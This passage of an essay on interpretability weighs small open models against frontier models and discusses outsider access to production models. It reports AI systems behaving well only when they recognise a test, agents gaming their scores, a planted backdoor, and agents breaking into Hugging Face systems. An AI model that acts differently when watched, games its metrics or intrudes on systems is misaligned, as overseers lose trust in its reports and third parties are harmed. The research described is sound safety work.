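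The group would do better to predict what the circuit does and how its parts connect, rather than its layer or exact strength. In the accountant example, it could predict that the large model represents "accountant" before it writes the article, that replacing this representation with the one for "lawyer" will change "an" to "a", and that this change passes through a separate representation of the article. The prediction is confirmed if the swap works on new sentences, random changes of the same size don't, and blocking the article representation removes the effect.

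To refute the claim, researchers would have to find the "accountant" representation, replace it thoroughly, and see the model's choice of "a" or "an" stay the same. Failing to find the representation refutes the claim only if the same tool can find a mechanism already known to exist in that model. Researchers can also miss a circuit when the model has a backup for it. In Pythia 1B, removing the heads that attend to the recipient's name raised IOI accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the giver's name lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 and made the model prefer the wrong name. Researchers should also measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer, not just which answer ranks first. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the giver's name left the top answer almost unchanged but cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95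 logits.

Only the company behind a production model, or someone it gives access to, could run these tests on it, but any group with enough hardware could run them on Kimi K2. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2's weights take up about a terabyte, more than a machine with eight 80 GB chips can hold. Training transcoders for a model that size would be a huge project, but the steering method of Maar and colleagues only requires running the model and reading and changing its activations. A well-funded university group could do that, or a shared service could do it for many groups.

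Outsiders can also test some predictions on production models through the ordinary interface. A weakness in the circuit should cause a particular mistake, as it did on long lists with OpenAI's weight-sparse circuit for nested lists. If a trillion-parameter model made a similarly unusual mistake under the predicted conditions, that would be evidence for the circuit, though another mechanism might have the same flaw. If it made no mistake, the model might lack the circuit, or it might have the circuit and a backup that corrects its errors.

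## Whether small-model work keeps its value as frontier models advance

Small-model research might lose value each year as frontier models improve, because a circuit traced in Qwen-3 today may do little to help researchers understand the models that companies sell in 2028. But small models are improving too, and the newest ones can do things that only frontier models could do a year or two ago. Figures support both views, because frontier models differ from small ones in several ways and not all of these differences are growing.

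### What the gap consists of

Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, whose weights are secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model can't work out such facts, so it must have stored them to answer correctly, and storing more facts takes more parameters. Li measured how accuracy rises with size in 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, then used closed models' scores to estimate their sizes. The estimates are rough, and one of 3 trillion parameters could mean anything from about 1 trillion to 9 trillion. Even so, several closed models are plausibly bigger than the largest open one, which is over a hundred times the size of a 15-billion-parameter model.

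Newer frontier models are not always bigger than older ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. Both were probably much smaller than GPT-4, an older and less capable model.

Small models are closer to the frontier in capability than in size. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single gaming GPU match frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Models that fit on such a GPU have up to about 33 billion parameters, but some much smaller ones also do well. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet seven months earlier. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular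 benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

A rough check with newer models gives a similar answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, scores 144.9, and Claude Opus 4.1, released six months earlier in August 2025, scores 144.7. The uncertainty range on each score is about ten points wide, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so the true lag could easily be several months shorter or longer.

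Falling prices are weaker evidence that small models are catching up, because a company can lower its price without changing the model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributes this to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms.

The gap between the best open and closed models is a separate question. The table combines estimates of it listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* with one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

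| Estimate | Skill | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Spatial reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag grew slightly while AISI's shrank, so there's no clear trend. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The best open models are mostly far too large for a university to trace, so this lag matters less to outside researchers than the lag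 for small models.

The architectures of both small open models and frontier models are changing. In ordinary attention, each token is compared with all earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI measured how long closed models took to start answering. Adding 10,000 tokens delayed GPT-5.6 Terra by 0.07 seconds when the prompt had 100,000 tokens and by 0.22 seconds when it had a million. The delay for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.13 seconds in both cases. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently handle long prompts very differently, so a small model that resembles one company's design may not resemble the other's.

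Many open models now also use kinds of attention that need less compute. Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of earlier tokens, for every ordinary attention layer. Circuit tracing freezes ordinary attention patterns, so tracing a model like this would require a new method. Qwen3.5 comes in a 2-billion-parameter version, so outsiders can work on that problem without a large model.

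Small models probably trail frontier models most in long reasoning and in agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%. *Reevaluating AI 2027* gives METR's figures as 30 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 186 minutes for Claude Mythos. There seem to be no comparable figures for models with under 15 billion parameters.

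Results for written reasoning suggest what such figures might look like. DeepSeek trained several smaller models to imitate its large reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, of 79.8% for R1, 69.7% for the 14-billion-parameter copy, 55.5% for the 7-billion one and 28.9% for the 1.5-billion one. On MATH, an easier test, even the smallest copy scores 83.9%. A researcher who compared the models only on MATH would greatly underestimate how much ability the smaller ones lose.

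### A behavior that only a production model showed

Google DeepMind says most interpretability techniques work poorly on today's important behaviors, because these involve large models, complex environments, agents and long reasoning. In circuit tracing, an attribution graph covers the choice of one token, but an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens before it does something harmful. The decisive step may be a sentence near the beginning.

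Some behaviors also appear first in production models. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and when it recognized one, it chose the most ethical action in order to pass, so the tests no longer measured how it would behave when it thought the situation was real.

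Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to get around this. They used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive the vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activity and measured the model's behavior again, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

The true rate could be higher than that figure, because the vector only partly suppressed the awareness. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activity can itself cause bad behavior. Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty. One check is to subtract random vectors of the same strength and see whether misalignment rises as much.

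Pessimists about small models have a good case here, because nobody could have discovered the broken tests by tracing Gemma-2-2B. The successful method didn't use circuits either, and sparse autoencoders, which took the field years to develop, did no better than the vector from one pair of prompts.

But steering doesn't need a large model, since the rhyme experiments used the same kind of vector on models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Researchers can also train evaluation awareness into an open model by finetuning it on synthetic documents, as work cited by Google DeepMind did. If they also train the model to misbehave at a set rate outside tests, they can check whether steering recovers that rate or overshoots it, which Anthropic couldn't do with Sonnet. As with other planted behaviors, a success would be weaker evidence than a failure.

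### What small models catch up on

Optimists can point out that some frontier behaviors have spread quickly. OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering in September 2024, and by late January 2025 anyone could download DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter copy of R1. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the production model that outsiders could not trace, scores 127.6 on the ECI, 17 points below Qwen 3.5 Flash.

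A small model that behaves like a frontier model may work differently inside. The small models distilled from R1 learned to reason by imitating its text, but a model can learn to write similar text through a different mechanism. Researchers still have to check a small model's circuits against those of larger models.

Knowledge also limits how far small models can catch up. If a model stores at most b bits of facts per parameter, then storing F bits takes at least this many parameters:

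N ≥ F / b

Li cites estimates of b between about 2 and 4. At 2 bits per parameter, a 2-billion-parameter model can hold 4 billion bits. Specifying one founding year out of about 500 takes 9 bits, so even if the model stored nothing else, it could hold at most about 440 million such years, however well it was trained.

The data fit this. Among open models of the same size, newer ones were hardly better at Li's questions than older ones. Accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had followed a published trend for general capability per parameter, accuracy would have risen by 0.0129 a month.

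Small models will probably keep gaining behaviors that depend on skill, such as planning and multi-step reasoning, but improve much less at behaviors that depend on knowing many facts. Some behaviors need both. For example, a model may recognize a safety test partly because it has stored a lot of text about how companies test models, in which case small models would develop this awareness late or in a cruder form.

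If the lag stays at one year, a hypothetical worrying behavior that appears in a production model in January 2027 would appear in a traceable small model in January 2028. If training transcoders then takes three months and the study takes six, the results would arrive in October 2028. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier would have risen by about 25 points since January 2027, three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

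That is slow, but a constant lag delays each year's research equally, so it doesn't make small-model work less valuable over time. The value would decline only if the lag grew or if less time remained before artificial general intelligence arrived. Google DeepMind takes the chance of that arrival within two to five years seriously enough to particularly value research that pays off in that window.

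The lag between open models and the frontier could grow. *Keeping up with the GPTs* says many makers of open models have about a tenth of the leading companies' computing power, and tentatively attributes the steady lag to a steady gap in computing power. Export controls and new American data centers could widen that gap, and companies such as Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of releasing fewer open models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models, told Turing Post that the frontier might pull further ahead of small academic models in 2026. He doesn't expect open models to catch up, but he calls them the engine of the next ten years of AI research because they allow a kind of exploration that companies can't really nurture.

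### When AI agents run the experiments

Small models have been useful partly because a student can run many experiments on them. AI agents can now do that too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

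Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote code for it, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200. A separate program scored the result on each of several benchmarks:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A score of 1 means the method removed the failure completely, and 0 means it changed nothing. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls below the ordinary average when the scores are uneven. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

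For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from the humans' ideas didn't help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

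A university group can afford to use agents this way. At Chen and colleagues' figure of $4 an hour per agent, a full search takes up to 240 agent-hours and costs at most $960 in fees, plus about 75 GPU-hours of training. For the human researchers, 240 hours at $150 an hour would cost $36,000. The code is public, as is the code for Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (2026), an agent that repairs safety failures by finetuning.

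Companies can do this too, without using a small model. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Outsiders who search for training fixes on small models are now competing with agents that work directly on the production model.

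However, outsiders can keep their comparative advantage despite automation. In the earlier invented example, the lab gave up two traces for each validation, and the university gave up a third of a trace. If agents make validation *a* times faster at the lab and *b* times faster at the university, but don't speed up tracing, these amounts become 2/a and 1/(3b). The university keeps its advantage in validation as long as *a* is less than six times *b*.

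Labs have far more money for agents. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. But when a whole search costs under $1,000 in fees, a good question helps more than a bigger budget. Automation probably increases outsiders' advantage in work where they have a question and a reliable test, but reduces it in work where their only advantage was patience.

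Agents do worst where no reliable test exists. Chen and colleagues expect agents to struggle with failures that have no benchmark, and with failures that appear only during days of agentic work, since each attempt then takes days. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that research that people can't easily check will contain unnoticed errors. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same errors, so a hundred agreeing results can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

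Agents also game their scores. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

In circuit tracing, agents are well suited to raising a transcoder's replacement score, which they can compute on a small model in minutes. But they might raise it by finding transcoders that skip steps in the computation, as the cross-layer transcoder did on the hand-built XOR network. Somebody has to build the planted circuits that would expose this and decide in advance what counts as a correct graph. Agents can help with this work, but an agent that designs both the method and its test may make the same mistake in both.

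### What ages fastest

Descriptions of a single model lose value fastest. Few people will need to know how Gemma-2-2B recalls state capitals once the model falls out of use. Reports that small models lack some ability can be out of date within a year. Rankings of transcoder designs last longer, until a change in architecture forces researchers to repeat the comparison. Software that assumes ordinary attention is also vulnerable to changes in architecture.

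Counterexamples and controls keep their value longest. The XOR network will still show that perfect reconstruction can hide a wrong mechanism, however large models become. The finding that random features can suppress an answer as well as labeled ones applies to any intervention, whether the direction came from a transcoder or a steering vector. Researchers may still lose interest in these results, so, as with software, it is safer to develop tests that work for many kinds of tools. Studies across several model sizes also keep some value, because later researchers can add newer models and check whether the trend continues.

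### Signs to watch for

The most direct evidence would be a yearly measurement of how far models with under 15 billion parameters lag the frontier, with separate figures for knowledge, reasoning and agentic tasks. If the lag on agentic tasks stays at about a year until 2028, the optimists are right about most of the important points. If it grows to two or three years, small models will be poorly suited to studying agents, even if they score well on science questions.

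Researchers could also repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on each new generation of small open models, without first training them to be aware of tests. If suppressing awareness of tests raises the rate of misbehavior, and random vectors don't, then evaluation awareness has appeared in models that outsiders can trace. If several generations show no such effect, evaluation awareness is probably one of the behaviors that small models can't show unless they are trained to.

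A third sign is whether findings transfer to larger models. Groups that trace small models could publish predictions about larger open models before anyone tests those predictions, and record how many are correct. A success rate no better than guessing would be strong evidence against the value of small-model work, even if the small models kept improving.

To test whether agents could automate this work, researchers could give them a set of tracing methods with known but unpublished flaws and ask which methods to trust. If the agents reliably found the flaws without a score to optimize, they would be doing the work that outsiders now do best.

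## Pressing for access to production models

Outside researchers who want to trace a production model can ask the company that owns it for access. Access can range from a chat window to a copy of the weights, and many kinds are useless for circuit tracing.

### Levels of access

| Level | What outsiders can do | Steps of circuit tracing it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read answers | None, though they can check for a predicted mistake |
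| Output probabilities | See how likely each next token is | None, though they can measure how a change of prompt shifts the answer |
| Activations through a controlled interface | Read, and perhaps change, the model's activity while it runs on the company's machines | Possibly all, depending on what the interface allows |
| Full weights | Run and alter the model on their own machines | All |
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | Also see what the model learned from, and when | All, with better-matched transcoders and a view of how circuits form |

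*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that closed models can't support mechanistic research at all. Open weights are enough for some questions, but others also require the training data or code.

Output text can prove that a behavior exists, but it is weak evidence about the underlying model. Companies change closed models, sometimes without notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's scores on a prime number recognition test shifted by as much as 60% within three months in 2023. The text also comes from a product that may include a hidden system prompt, filters or a calculator. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in an open model and predicts from it that Claude will get a certain kind of sum wrong. If Claude gets it right, the model may lack that circuit, or the product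 may have used a calculator.

Probabilities would allow finer tests, such as measuring how strongly Claude prefers "an" to "a" before "accountant". But Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that lets users look up the probability of any token they choose. They also know of no closed model that gives users access to its internal states.

An interface might only let researchers read a model's activations. With enough recordings of each MLP's inputs and outputs, they could train transcoders and see which features are active on a prompt. To test those features, they would also need permission to change activations.

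The edges of a graph normally require a backward pass, but there is a way around that. Once the software has frozen the attention patterns, the scaling factors and the other features, everything between two features is linear. Researchers can therefore change the source feature s and read the result at the target t:

w(s→t) = (change in the input to t) / (change in the activation of s)

If raising "Texas" from 6 to 8 raises the input to "say Austin" from 3.5 to 4.5, the weight is 0.5. Each run gives all the edges out of one feature, so a graph with 500 features takes about 500 runs.

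### What outsiders have been allowed to see

So far, outsiders have mostly had access to documents, answers or statistics. In October 2026, three members of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without seeing model internals, for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They described the review as relatively lightweight and expected different terms for later ones. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

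Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. It also says that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions in categories set in advance, including model architecture.

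Such tools could include ones for reading activations. But the work from inside companies that METR lists for 2026 is about risk reports, the speed of research and the systems that monitor AI agents, not circuits.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. Its November 2024 report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes giving the model tasks in areas such as biology and hacking and grading the results, a kind of test that doesn't involve the model's internals.

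Anthropic also ran a pilot in spring 2026 that gave outsiders data on how people use Claude. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages, not the conversations or anything from inside the model (Anthropic, 2026). The Stanford group was surprised to find that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations.

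The European Commission has a legal right to more access. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That seems broad enough to cover activations, though the article doesn't mention them. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate models, so an academic could examine a production model on its behalf.

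### The argument for more

The case for giving outsiders access to internals has three premises:

1. Researchers can check some claims about a production model only on that model.
2. A company's assessment of itself is not enough.
3. Companies can give outsiders controlled access safely.

Some claims are about one particular model. For example, Anthropic found, by changing Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity, that the model behaved well partly because it recognized tests. No experiment on Gemma can confirm or refute that finding. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) notes that worry about powerful models motivates much of the field, but most of its methods require weights and activations, which the makers of those models often keep secret.

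Still, the premise applies to fewer claims than it might seem to. Researchers can check general claims, such as that language models plan ahead, on a very large open model. To show that a model can cause some harm, they need only the text it produces.

METR's access to private documents allowed it to test what a company tells the public. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

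METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it left out how close the judgment about the threshold was.

This supports the premise, but documents and internal data were enough to expose the problem. The stronger reason outsiders need activations is that a company might publish only its favorable graphs, and outsiders could check for this if they chose the prompts.

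Keeping the weights on the company's machines removes the most obvious danger, that thieves will steal them from a less secure partner. METR (2026), for example, reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried and failed to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A university department would probably be an easier target.

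Activations can leak weights too. Part of a model is linear, and a linear step that takes d numbers as input is determined by d independent examples of its input and output. For a model as wide as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, d is 8,192. A 50-token prompt supplies up to 50 examples. If researchers could see the raw vectors on both sides of the step, about 160 prompts could therefore be enough to recover its weights, ignoring rounding errors, and an honest group could use that many in a week.

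A safer interface would return only feature activations and edges. Each edge is one number, and an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million entries. At 1,000 edges per graph, a thief would need at least 67,000 graphs to work out an arbitrary matrix of that size, and a company could easily notice that many requests.

Trade secrets are harder to protect without making the research less useful. An unedited attribution graph gives the layer of every feature, so it reveals roughly how many layers the model has, and Anthropic can demand redactions about architecture. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's highest-level conclusions but omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed to keep it from other AI developers. A risk assessment may still be useful after such redactions, but a paper on a circuit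 would be much less useful if readers couldn't see the circuit. The company could instead renumber the layers or group them into bands.

The usage-data pilot suggests that giving outside researchers access takes a lot of staff time. Anthropic describes the pilot as resource-intensive and slow by an AI lab's standards, mostly because each dataset needed the same legal and privacy review as internal work. Anthropic's own teams refine their questions over weeks, but the outside researchers couldn't, because every new version would have needed another review. They practiced on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

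Circuit tracers would face much the same difficulty. They would develop an experiment on Gemma, get a limited number of runs on Claude, and have little chance to adjust the experiment for differences between the models.

### Small "analog" models

Companies could avoid these problems by publishing a different model. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law requiring every company that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The four researchers work at the company Martian.

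The company would train the analog on the same data as the original, with a similar design and 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. It would finish with distillation, training the analog to imitate the original's outputs. Anyone could then download the weights, the training scripts and a general description of the data. The analog of a trillion-parameter model would have 5 to 50 billion parameters, and a university could trace one at the lower end of that range. The range also helps keep the original's size secret, because an analog with 8 billion parameters could come from a model with anywhere from 160 billion to 1.6 trillion.

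Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. Most of that pays for 5,700 GPU-hours of initial training. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train on roughly 200 billion tokens with H100s, if the model uses all its parameters for each token. If the frontier model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, training the analog on the same data would take 75 times as long and cost over $5 million. That would be only 5% or 6% of the assumed frontier training budget, but a much bigger request than the paper suggests.

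The more serious doubt is whether an analog would work like the original. Distillation trains the analog to produce similar outputs, but not to compute them in the same way, just as a transcoder can match a layer's output while computing it differently. The large model might get from Dallas to Austin through Texas, while the analog learned a direct link between the two cities. If both gave "Austin" the same probability, distillation wouldn't correct that difference. An analog can also store fewer facts and probably has fewer layers, so it may have to skip intermediate steps.

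The paper's evidence on transfer is mostly about steering. In one experiment, a vector that switched off a planted backdoor in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked, after translation, in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It cut the trigger's success rate from almost 100% to less than 5%. In another experiment, seven steering directions transferred from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

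In these experiments, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. A vector that steers two models also doesn't show that they share a circuit. Translating the backdoor vector required a mapping between the two models' activations, so only the company could translate it for a closed model.

Upadhyay and colleagues call transfer reliable early in the paper but later list it among the risks, because the research is at an early stage and some behaviors may appear only in frontier models. They also point to Meta's Llama models, which have supported a great deal of safety research. But Meta didn't make them as small copies of a secret model, so the Llama models' success is evidence for open weights in general.

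A university group could test the main assumption now. Qwen-3 0.6B is about 4% of the size of Qwen-3 14B, within the proposed range. The 14B model represents "accountant" before it writes "an", while the 0.6B model never writes "an" when it should. Researchers could distill the large model into the small one until the small one uses "an" correctly, then replace its representation of "accountant" with "lawyer". If the article changed to "a", as it should in the 14B model, distillation would have preserved the planning. If the small model had instead learned "an" from the wording of the definitions, the article would probably stay the same.

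Even a faithful analog would carry some risk, because a company can't take back weights it has released. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people can finetune open models to remove their safeguards and then share the altered versions. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest output filters as one protection, but anyone who runs the model themselves can leave these out. Their proposed security check before release is more useful, as is the model's small size.

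### Supervised access to activations

A company could keep its model's weights private and let outsiders submit experiments to run on the model, much as remote services already do for open models. If the company has already trained a transcoder, as Anthropic did for Haiku, tracing another prompt takes little compute. Outsiders could choose prompts that the company had not, set interventions in advance and publish the results whatever they were.

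That would test whether the published graphs were typical, but it would not reveal faults in the transcoder, because every graph would share them. To find those faults, outsiders would have to send the company training code to run, which would take a lot of compute for a large dictionary of features. A check that needs less compute and no transcoder is to ask the company to add a steering vector, as in the rhyme experiments.

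Some investigations would need more than activations. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, METR listed what independent investigators would need. According to The Decoder, the list includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. One question is whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior, and investigators can't determine that from a circuit in the finished model alone.

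### Working inside the company

Embedded researchers avoid many of the technical problems, since they use the company's own machines. They also get the informal knowledge that outsiders lack, because Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

The usual objection is that people who depend on a company's goodwill will not criticize it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

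Anthropic announced its terms a month after SE Gyges wrote, and they address part of this concern. METR can publish without the company's consent and say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but these rules don't cover friendships. The company compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. That comparison overstates their independence, because Anthropic can end the arrangement, while a bank can't remove its examiners.

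METR's record is some evidence against the worry. It contradicted Anthropic on the early-warning threshold while relying on Anthropic for access. Losing one company would also not end its work, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

A single researcher can seek access through a fellowship or a job. Anthropic's staff mentored Michael Hanna on circuit-tracer, and he later studied planning with one of those mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen. That work used open models, so a fellowship may bring advice and computing power without access to Claude. A job is probably the surest way to trace a production model, but the public then loses an outside researcher who could have checked the company's work.

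### Is advocacy a good use of an academic's time?

Whether to press for access depends partly on who would benefit. A campaign for embedded evaluators mainly helps organizations like METR and the public that reads their reports. A professor who campaigned for it might never be embedded at Anthropic. Analog models or a supervised interface would help every group in the field, including those that didn't campaign for them, so each group has a reason to leave the campaigning to others, as with shared transcoders.

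Campaigning for access to a production model can be worthwhile even when success is unlikely, because the benefit could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful campaign would let 20 groups trace a production model, and that the results would be worth five years of method work to each group. Success would then be worth 100 years of work, so a year of campaigning is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. If doubts about the tracing method reduce the value of the results to one year of work per group, the campaign must raise the chance by more than five points.

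A university group acting alone would struggle to get access like METR's. Anthropic opened its offices to METR after weeks of news about AI agents acting outside their instructions, and after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly committed to doing so. METR was also well placed to accept, because it had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year and had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Few academics can offer anything similar, and another open letter from a computer science department would probably add little.

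The doubt about methods is a reason not to put advocacy first. If Anthropic let outsiders trace Claude now, their graphs would have the faults that researchers have already found on small models. A graph that ran straight from the question to the answer could mean that Claude had memorized the answer, or that the cross-layer transcoder had skipped a step. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability needs agreed ways of judging methods more than it needs new methods. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, similarly said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

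Academics have reason to press for access before the methods are perfect. Access would itself reveal faults in the methods that don't show up on small models, and companies and regulators are setting the terms now. If the first agreements cover only documents and conversations, later ones may copy them. Responding to a consultation or offering to serve as an expert for the Commission takes a few days, so an academic can do either without giving up a research program.

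Circuit tracers can also work out exactly what access the campaign should ask for, which other advocates can't do. A university group could build a supervised tracing interface for an open model such as Gemma 3 27B, with limits on what it returns. The group could then invite others to try to reconstruct the weights through the interface, and publish how many requests that took and which experiments the limits ruled out. A company that refused activation access for fear of theft would then have to explain why the measured risk was too high.
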